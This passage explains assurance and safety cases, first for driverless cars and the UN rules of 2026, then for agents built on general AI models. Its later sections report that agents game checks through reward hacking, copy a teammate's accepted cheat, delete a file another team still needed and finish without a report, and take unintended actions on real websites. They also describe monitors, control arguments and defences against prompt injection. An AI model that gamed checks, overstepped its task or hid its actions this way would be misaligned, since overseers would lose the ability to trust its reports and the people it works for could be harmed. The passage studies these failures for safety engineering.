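An assurance case describes one version of a car, but companies update their software every few weeks. If engineers retrain the pedestrian detector, the proofs of G2 and G3 still hold, but the measurements behind G4 no longer apply. If they raise the top speed to 13 metres per second, the stopping distance grows from 10 to 16.9 metres. G3 is then false until they move the braking point from 14 to about 21 metres, and A1 needs a longer distance too.

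Software can do some of this bookkeeping. Yan, Foster and colleagues, whose templates turn controlled English into formal requirements, also use software to send each requirement to a suitable verification tool and put the result into the assurance case as evidence. When the model of the robot's software changes, engineers can rerun the process instead of searching the case by hand. This updates only the evidence that the tools can compute, so someone still has to reconsider the claims that rest on judgment.

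Developers can also easily miss that a change affects a claim. Before Waymo's school-bus recall, an assurance case would have helped only if it had recorded that the claim about school buses depended on how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users.

Developers can attach warning limits to claims and check them in service. UL 4600 calls these safety performance indicators. Suppose the company finds three violations of the perception contract in 5,000 encounters. If G4 were true, three or more would occur only about 1.4 per cent of the time, so the engineers should stop relying on G4 until they can explain the violations. Near misses give earlier warning than crashes. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, summarises European Commission research on data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. A measure based on the distance to the vehicle ahead ranked a random crash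 as more dangerous than random normal driving 88 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for the time left before a collision.

### The Nimrod and confirmation bias

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct. The aircraft had a safety case, but he found that a careful one would have revealed the danger and prevented the loss. BAE Systems, which prepared the Nimrod's safety case, had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

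Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that the method encourages this kind of failure. People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, which psychologists call confirmation bias. A team that wants to support G4 may collect plenty of recordings from clear days and explain away the few misses. Leveson recommended that engineers instead try to show how the system could be unsafe, and pointed out that there was little evidence that safety cases work.

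Numbers can make a weak argument look stronger than it is. Suppose a case depends on ten claims, all of them necessary, and assessors are 95 per cent confident in each. If the claims are independent, the confidence that all ten are true is about 60 per cent. If the claims are either all true or all false, it is 95 per cent, and if at most one can be false, it is 50 per cent. The result also changes if someone merges two claims into one and gives the merged claim 95 per cent. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined published techniques for calculating such confidence and showed that the techniques could give implausible results.

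### Looking for defeaters

Defenders of assurance cases have responded by making doubt part of the argument. A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false or its support inadequate, and it can attack different parts of the case:

- Someone steps out from behind a van nine metres ahead, so A1 is false.
- The labelled recordings for G4 were also in the training data, so the evidence is unreliable.
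- The recordings are sound but nearly all come from daytime, so they do not support a claim about a domain that includes night.

The developers record each defeater and either answer it or change the case. For the van, they could have the car slow down near anything that hides the pavement. They could also exclude streets with parked vans from the domain, but then the car would be of little use in a city.

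Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby build this search into their method, Assurance 2.0. They want the narrower claims to imply the broader one as strictly as possible, so that most of the doubt lies in the evidence and the assumptions. Developers must then look for defeaters until they find no remaining doubt that would change the decision.

The method also asks how well the evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. One measure compares the probability of the evidence E if the claim C is true with its probability if C is false:

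P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C)

Suppose perception violates its contract in either 1 of 10,000 encounters, the rate G4 allows, or 1 of 1,000. A test of 1,000 encounters with no violations is only about 2.5 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one. With 10,000 encounters and no violations, it is about 8,100 times as likely. An official certificate that the staff attended safety training might be almost equally likely at either rate, in which case it adds almost no support for G4.

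This answers part of Leveson's criticism, but a team can search for defeaters half-heartedly, and it cannot record a hazard that nobody has thought of. Outsiders may be better at finding faults because they did not build the system. AVSC (2025), a best-practice guide from an industry consortium, gives assessors criteria for finding gaps in a case and judging whether the evidence supports its claims. But independent assessors can also be careless. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod project, had accepted the work without checking it properly.

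### Evidence that assurance cases improve safety

There is little evidence on whether assurance cases work. A 2017 study for NASA by John Knight and colleagues found that practitioners valued them but that hardly anyone had measured their effect. Earlier work by Knight and others found fallacies in real safety arguments, which shows that writing an argument down does not make it sound, though it does let someone else find the mistake.

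Britain's offshore oil industry is the best-known historical comparison. An explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, and from 1992 the law required a safety case for each installation. British waters have had no platform disaster of that size since. But Piper Alpha was the only one in the first 21 years of production, and at that rate there would be about a 20 per cent chance of going 34 years without another. The industry also got a new regulator and better equipment in the same period, so even a clear improvement would not show that the safety cases caused it.

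A controlled experiment would give two groups of engineers the same design, containing faults known only to the experimenters, ask one group to write an assurance case, and count the faults each group finds. This would measure how much writing a case helps engineers find faults, but it could not show whether a company would delay a profitable product to fix them.

### The UN rules of June 2026

Regulators have adopted the method without waiting for such evidence. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum of vehicle regulators approved the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two texts with shared technical content. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the EU and Japan, where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. It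 binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template that countries such as the United States and China can adopt or ignore, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

Japan's representative told the forum in March that both texts rely more on a company's procedures, its safety case and later monitoring than on tests with a pass mark, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A manufacturer needs a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout a vehicle's life. Auditors must check this system, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

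The safety case must show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk within its operating domain. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity". The company supports its safety case with simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, and must show that its simulator is credible. Authorities may ask for demonstrations or further tests.

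After approval, the company has to monitor its vehicles, report safety-relevant events and update its list of hazards with what it learns. Vehicles must also record data for investigators. These duties would apply to claims such as G4, which can become false when traffic changes even if the software stays the same.

"No unreasonable risk" has no numerical threshold. Carmakers' main safety standard defines unreasonable risk roughly as risk that is unacceptable in the circumstances by society's moral standards. The UN texts also require the system to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, guidance proposed in July would let manufacturers explain how they determine and apply this concept, without presuming that any one approach is better.

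The choice of model driver can determine which crashes count as failures. Suppose someone steps out 16 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 metres per second. A model driver who reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 5 metres per second squared stops after 15 metres, so a collision counts as a software failure. If the model driver takes 0.75 seconds to react, the stopping distance is 17.5 metres and the same collision counts as unavoidable.

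The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, supported the draft but made a similar objection. It told NHTSA that nobody could yet measure the human comparison and that the draft did not specify how many scenarios were enough. It also objected to the absolute rule that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions" and preferred unreasonable risk as the only criterion. The industry has an interest in flexible rules, but the absolute rule does conflict with any assurance case that, like the one for G1, allows some failures.

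The same comments raise questions about the independent review that the draft requires. The draft did not specify several details that are important in light of the Nimrod crash: whether the reviewer must come from outside the company, what qualifications they need, and who is responsible if they approve a case and a fault emerges later.

Regulators are still finding gaps in their own rules. GlobalAutoRegs records that in September Britain listed requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment instructions, and that in October it suggested possible new requirements for cars whose remote support fails to respond. Waymo's cars had that problem during the San Francisco power cut. In May, experts discussed whether the definition of "other road user" should include animals, and some asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on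 Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) describes the rules as a beginning, not the "definitive validation of this technology".

### National rules and aviation

Countries differ mainly in who examines the evidence and when:

| Regime | Standard | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | At least a competent and careful driver, no unreasonable risk | An approval authority, before sale |
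| Great Britain | At least careful and competent human drivers | The government, before use on the road |
| United States | General vehicle standards, none yet for the driving software | The manufacturer, with NHTSA investigating afterwards |
| China, from July 2027 | At least a competent, attentive driver, no unreasonable risk | Regulators and outside testers, before launch |
| European aviation guidance | Objectives for data, training and the trained model | The aviation regulator, before certification |

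Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a statement of safety principles, which the government will use to decide whether to authorise a vehicle. The government began consulting on a draft on 17 June, in *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft's ten principles cover topics including anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules and adapting to road conditions. According to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the government had earlier concluded that explainability did not need its own principle. Without an explanation, though, an investigator may be unable to tell whether a car broke a rule because of a false belief or a wrong priority. In *UN automated driving regulation*, Gardner (2026) expects the UN rules to inform the technical side of British approval.

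In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the law requires federal vehicle standards to be objective. A safety case fits this system badly because assessing it takes judgement. The proposed SELF DRIVE Act would require manufacturers to complete a safety case and give it to the regulator on request, but they would not need approval first, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, objected that companies would not have to submit their cases routinely, Smart Cities Dive reported.

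A House panel advanced the bill on 10 February 2026. The bill would also override state laws on autonomous vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). That could matter a good deal, since a state agency barred Waymo from California's freeways in November. By June, the House committee responsible for vehicle safety had passed part of a broader transport bill without major provisions on autonomous vehicles, according to Holland & Knight (2026). NHTSA is preparing voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on safety cases, and it is accepting comments until July 2027.

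China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July. It applies to new types of vehicle from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* describes three layers of checking: a review of the company's safety capability, an audit of its safety documents, and tests by a third party in simulation, on a track and on the road. *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* (Xiao and Ge, 2026) reports that the standard includes a 17-page appendix on how to compile the documents. The compulsory third-party tests make the standard stricter than the UN draft, which left such tests to each country.

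The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them, but not systems that operate without people. Applicants are expected to provide evidence that the training data represent the intended operating conditions, that the model performs well on new data, and that small changes to its input do not cause large changes in its output. Formal methods are one way to show this stability.

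None of these regimes requires formal proof. Aviation comes closest to rewarding it. Since 2011, a supplement to the main standard for conventional aircraft software has let companies replace some tests with proofs. Under the UN rules, a company could include the proof of G2 in its safety case or support the same claim with tests and reviews.

Some newer designs may not allow such a proof. In October, Japan asked the UN working group to consider end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to driving decisions. In its paper, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, Japan warns that investigators can see little of how such a model decides and may struggle to find the cause of an accident. Such a car may have no separate belief that someone is within 14 metres, so a model checker would have nothing to start from, and G2 would be another claim to measure rather than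 prove.

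## Robots and software agents run by general AI models

A general AI model, trained on huge collections of text and images, will attempt almost any job someone describes to it, whereas an end-to-end driving model only drives. Developers connect the general model to a robot's cameras and motors, or to a computer's files and commands, and a user states a goal in ordinary words. The model interprets the goal and the scene, chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until it judges that the job is done.

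*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which one such agent was asked to free up space in a build cache, a store of intermediate files shared by several software teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. It satisfied F (space_freed). Almost anyone would also have wanted G (deleted → ¬needed), but a user who asks for more space doesn't usually state that condition, and file systems don't record who will need a file later.

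The methods that worked for the rescue robot are hard to apply to a general model. It has no list of plans to model-check, and a ten-word instruction from a vocabulary of 5,000 words can take about 10³⁷ forms, not counting the accompanying images. The model also has no fixed operating domain, since users decide from day to day what to ask for.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, give further reasons why safety cases from aviation and nuclear power fit these models badly. Developers discover what a model can do after training it, instead of specifying this beforehand. There is often no agreed right answer to test against, so developers argue that the system is no worse than whatever people used before. And when a company builds on another firm's model, that model may change without notice.

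### A safety case for a car that takes instructions

A vision-language-action model takes in images and words and produces movements. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, wrote a safety case for one of them, SimLingo, which drives by camera in the CARLA simulator and can follow a user's instructions. They worked as follows:

1. They listed five things the system must do, including interpreting the camera image, reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions.
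2. They listed nine driving situations, such as crossing an intersection, overtaking and reversing.
3. For each situation, they worked out what would happen if one of the five functions failed, and rated how severe, likely and controllable the result would be.
4. They added "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a harmless instruction.
5. They arranged the resulting claims in Goal Structuring Notation under the claim that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use.

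Much of the usual safety argument still applies, because hazards, contexts and claims divided by situation do not depend on how the software works inside. Two argument templates are new, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting safe ones. The safety case needs both, because a car that refused every instruction would trivially satisfy the first claim, just as the parked taxi avoided collisions by not moving.

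SimLingo is an end-to-end model with no separate beliefs to check, so engineers have to support claims about its decisions with tests instead of proofs. Those tests are difficult to design because "overtake" is safe on an empty road but dangerous before a blind bend, so someone has to label each combination of instruction and scene. By the zero-failure formula, to show that the car obeys fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous instructions, engineers must give it about 3,000 and it must reject them all. The result covers only instructions and scenes like those in the test.

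Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and adversarial instructions to future work. That is a large omission for a real taxi, where passengers often say things like "just pull in there". The case's top claim is also limited to the simulator, so it does not cover SimLingo on a real street.

### Right most of the time

If developers must rely on tests, they need to know what the scores measure. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The researchers ran every question six times and estimated how often a model that answered each variant in a family four times would get all 16 answers right.

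The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they got all 16 right for only 86 per cent of families. Small differences on one try became large ones:

| Model | Correct on one try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

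Some drop is inevitable, because a model that was right 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would get 16 answers in a row right only 61 per cent of the time. The best models do better than that because their errors cluster on particular questions, as with the pedestrian detector that always missed the same person. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs, so asking again and taking the majority answer cannot correct those errors.

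A second model may not catch these errors either. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused few errors. When developers use one model to check another, both may therefore fail on the same question, just as a camera and a laser scanner can both fail in heavy rain.

The most worrying result for robots is that vision accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers. Letting a model reason for longer helped much more with symbols than with pictures, so a robot that miscounts the cups on a tray probably won't correct the mistake that way. When the researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its consistency fell by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3.1 on visual ones.

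These percentages are not failure rates for everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People answered 90.8 per cent of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models did, and nobody tested how consistent people were over 16 answers. Kelly and colleagues also tested only single answers, whereas an agent acts many times in a row. If each of 500 steps succeeds with probability 0.999 and the agent never recovers from a mistake, it finishes the task correctly about 61 per cent of the time.

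### Passing the check without doing the job

An agent can also consistently do the wrong thing. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent, as the boat in CoastRunners did with its reward function. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure the share of runs in which agents cheat in this sense on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among the 20 models, the share ranged from 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Faisal. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1 per cent, and Grok 4.7 scored 50.9 per cent.

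Differences that large are unlikely to be due to chance, but the low scores are imprecise. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. The average also depends on which 25 scenarios Gray Swan chose, so a company cannot use it to predict how often an agent will cheat in its own offices. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models took the top four places, so replication by another group would be useful.

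Efroni notes that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at detecting cheating, and so plants shortcuts whose use a program can detect. This gives a dependable count for the planted shortcuts but not for others that the agent finds. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. A model that passes by cheating may appear to have an ability it lacks, which makes its score bad evidence for an assurance case.

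A rate measured on one agent may not hold for a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 per cent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Having an AI reviewer reject the teammate's cheat gave limited protection, since 34 per cent of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

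Suppose each of 100 agents independently cheats in 0.8 per cent of tasks. The chance that at least one cheats in the first round of tasks is 55 per cent, and the others may then copy it. The 0.8 per cent rate applies to agents working alone, so an argument about the team would need tests of the team.

Agents also cause problems outside tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions by the company's model Claude, some of them on real websites, including sites run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. According to a Korean forum's summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some failures by stating each task's targets, permitted actions and network boundaries more clearly. But ambiguous tasks also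 arise every day in real use, and few users will write what amounts to a new operating domain for each task.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to restore strong guarantees without looking inside the model. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose combining three components:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, including what the engineers are unsure about.
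- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The proof can concern each plan that the AI proposes instead of the AI itself. If W is the set of world models that the engineers consider possible, a guarantee for plan a might take the form

P𝓌(harm | a) ≤ ε for every w in W

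This guarantee has the same form as the earlier ones, but it could cover AI systems of any size. If a system carries out many plans, the limit ε on the probability that each plan causes harm has to be very small. If ε is one in a million and the system carries out 10,000 plans a day, the bound allows a 1 per cent chance of harm every day.

The main dispute is about the world model. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that researchers lack models of the physical world good enough to address the most serious threats, and cannot measure the world's current state precisely enough to use such models. One proposed application is a DNA synthesiser that provably never makes anything dangerous. Proving this would require predicting what an arbitrary sequence does in a human body, which nobody can do reliably.

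Defenders such as Nora Ammann, who replied to critics in 2025, argue that a model doesn't have to be complete to be useful. Engineers already rely on simplified models of bridges and aircraft, and they can account for what they don't know by allowing for a range of possibilities. The reachable sets for hidden pedestrians do this by assuming only a top speed. AI systems could also help write more detailed models than people have had time for.

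The reply is convincing for a chemical plant or a power grid, where engineers know the relevant quantities and can bound them. For a household robot, a range wide enough to include every child, pet and wet floor may rule out nearly every action, just as the car cannot pass a parked van. The model may also omit a hazard, and as with the crash simulator, even a small chance of that can outweigh a tiny ε.

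There is a similar dispute about the specification. Nobody can write a formula for "harm", which ranges from broken bones to bad financial advice. Supporters respond that nobody needs one, because a specification for a warehouse robot can limit its speed and force near people without defining human welfare. Such conservative limits can prevent many injuries, but they work because force is a good proxy for injury. No comparable quantity exists for an agent that drafts contracts or advises patients.

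A computer system is in some ways the best case for verification, since its rules are already formal. A verifier could prove that a clean-up plan deletes only files that no program has open. Yet the build-cache plan might have passed that check if the other team's software didn't have the file open at the time. Whether another team needs a file is a fact about people, and somebody would have to add it to the formal model.

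### What AI-written proofs change

Formal verification used to be extremely laborious. The 2009 proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years for roughly 8,700 lines of code. AI systems are now removing much of that labour. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), by Sergiu Bursuc, Max Tegmark and colleagues, tested whether off-the-shelf models could write programs with proofs from formal specifications. The models succeeded in 27 per cent of cases in the proof language Lean, 44 per cent in Verus and 82 per cent in Dafny, the tool used on the debris robot. Those models are already old. In 2026, AI helped to produce machine-checked proofs of results as hard as the Riemann hypothesis, so writing the proofs is unlikely to remain the main obstacle for ordinary software.

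A small, separate program checks every step of such a proof and rejects a wrong one, whether the AI that wrote it made a mistake or cheated. Nobody has to trust the AI, so a proof that passes is unusually strong evidence to get from a model that games other tests.

However, a proof checker cannot determine whether a theorem is worth proving. Suppose someone asks a model for a verified sorting program, and the model specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list can easily be proved to meet that specification. So if the same model writes the specification, the program and the proof, a person has to read at least the specification. In *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark of programming tasks in Lean, the best model's specifications were correct and complete only about half of the time. Models may also improve more slowly at writing specifications than at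 writing proofs, because a proof checker can grade millions of practice proofs automatically, while no program can check whether a specification matches what people want.

A program can have faults even when the theorem proved about it is true, as a case from early 2026 shows. Kim Morrison of the Lean project used Claude to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. The result came with a machine-checked proof that decompressing compressed data always gives back the original. Kiran Gopinathan then tested the program with random inputs and found two faults that the theorem did not cover. One was a memory error in Lean's runtime, which the proof assumed to be correct. The other was in the code that reads archive files, which nobody had verified.

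If proofs took little effort to produce, engineers in the pedestrian case could re-prove the braking rule and the stopping calculation after every software update. The proofs would not show how often the camera misses someone, whether the brakes still work as well as assumed, or whether the list of hazards is complete. They might still lead engineers to have a general model write a conventional controller once, with proofs, and run only that controller instead of letting the model drive the robot directly. This would restore the separate decision-maker that a model checker needs, but the system would lose some of the flexibility that made the general model attractive.

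### Checking actions against written rules

Developers already use a simple form of runtime assurance, in which ordinary software checks each action that the general model proposes against written rules. In *AgentSpec* (2025), Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun introduce a language for such rules, each with a trigger, conditions and a response. A rule for the build cache might be:

- Trigger: the agent is about to delete a file.
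- Condition: another team has opened the file in the past 30 days.
- Response: ask a person.

The researchers report that their rules prevented unsafe actions in over 90 per cent of cases with programming agents, and that each check took milliseconds. The threshold for requiring approval still matters, because if a rule requires it for every file, people will soon approve requests without reading them, just as F-16 pilots ignored warnings that sounded too early.

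Robots need rules that refer to their surroundings. *RoboGuard* (Zachary Ravichandran and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate language model to combine general rules with the robot's map and produce temporal-logic formulas for the current scene. "Do not block exits" might become G ¬parked_at_door_3. Other software then checks the robot's plan against these formulas and changes it if they conflict. In tests with instructions designed to make a robot cause harm, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans carried out from 92 per cent to below 2.5 per cent. The logical check is exact, but it relies on a language model to identify which doors are exits.

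*CaMeL*, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich (2025), offers a guarantee that an agent will not follow instructions hidden in the emails or web pages it reads. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program. Another reads the untrusted text but cannot take any action. Conventional software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every action against a policy. Text in an email therefore cannot add a step to the program, although it can still supply a false phone number, which the program may then use. With this protection, the agent completed 77 per cent of the tasks in a standard test, a fairly small drop from the 84 per cent completed by an agent without it.

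### Safety cases at AI laboratories

No list of rules covers everything that a general model might be asked to do, so AI companies have also begun to argue for the safety of the model as a whole. Joshua Clymer and colleagues described the main forms of argument in *Safety Cases* (2024). Three of them matter most at present:

| Argument | Claim | Typical evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
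| Inability | The model could not cause the harm even if it tried | Capability tests | It expires when a more capable model arrives |
| Control | Safeguards would stop the model | Tests of monitors and restrictions | Monitor and model may fail together |
| Trustworthiness | The model would not try | Tests of behaviour, such as cheating rates | Behaviour in tests may differ from behaviour in use |

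Safety cases now rely heavily on control arguments, because it is hard to argue that the strongest models are unable to cause harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions classifiers that examine the inputs and outputs of its released models in real time and block prohibited cyber activity. The company has also extended its monitoring to most internal use of its most advanced agents, but this monitoring is offline, so it may reveal a harmful action too late to prevent it.

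The value of a monitor depends on which cases it misses. Suppose an agent cheats in 0.8 per cent of tasks and a monitor misses 1 per cent of the cheats in its test set. If it missed the same share in use, 8 cheats would go undetected in every 100,000 tasks. But cheats in use may look more like ordinary work than those in the test set. If the monitor missed half of them, 400 would go undetected.

OpenAI adopted safety cases in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), after pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. It requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. Repeating the review fits Lee and colleagues' point that developers discover abilities after training, since each stage can reveal something the previous argument did not cover.

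OpenAI also has a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Assurance cases need measurable claims like this one, which is comparable to a vehicle's stopping distance. An agent that issues two commands a second could issue 70 more before it stops, so anyone arguing that the agent is safe has to show either that 70 commands cannot do serious damage or that something faster would block the dangerous ones.

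A laboratory that argues that its own model is safe has the same incentive to look for favourable evidence as the company that prepared the Nimrod's safety case. Companies that build products on the model are in a weaker position still, because the supplier may change it without notice. A robot manufacturer may then first learn from the robot's behaviour that its safety case is out of date. To reduce this risk, the manufacturer can ask for a contract that fixes the model's version, or repeat its tests before accepting each update.
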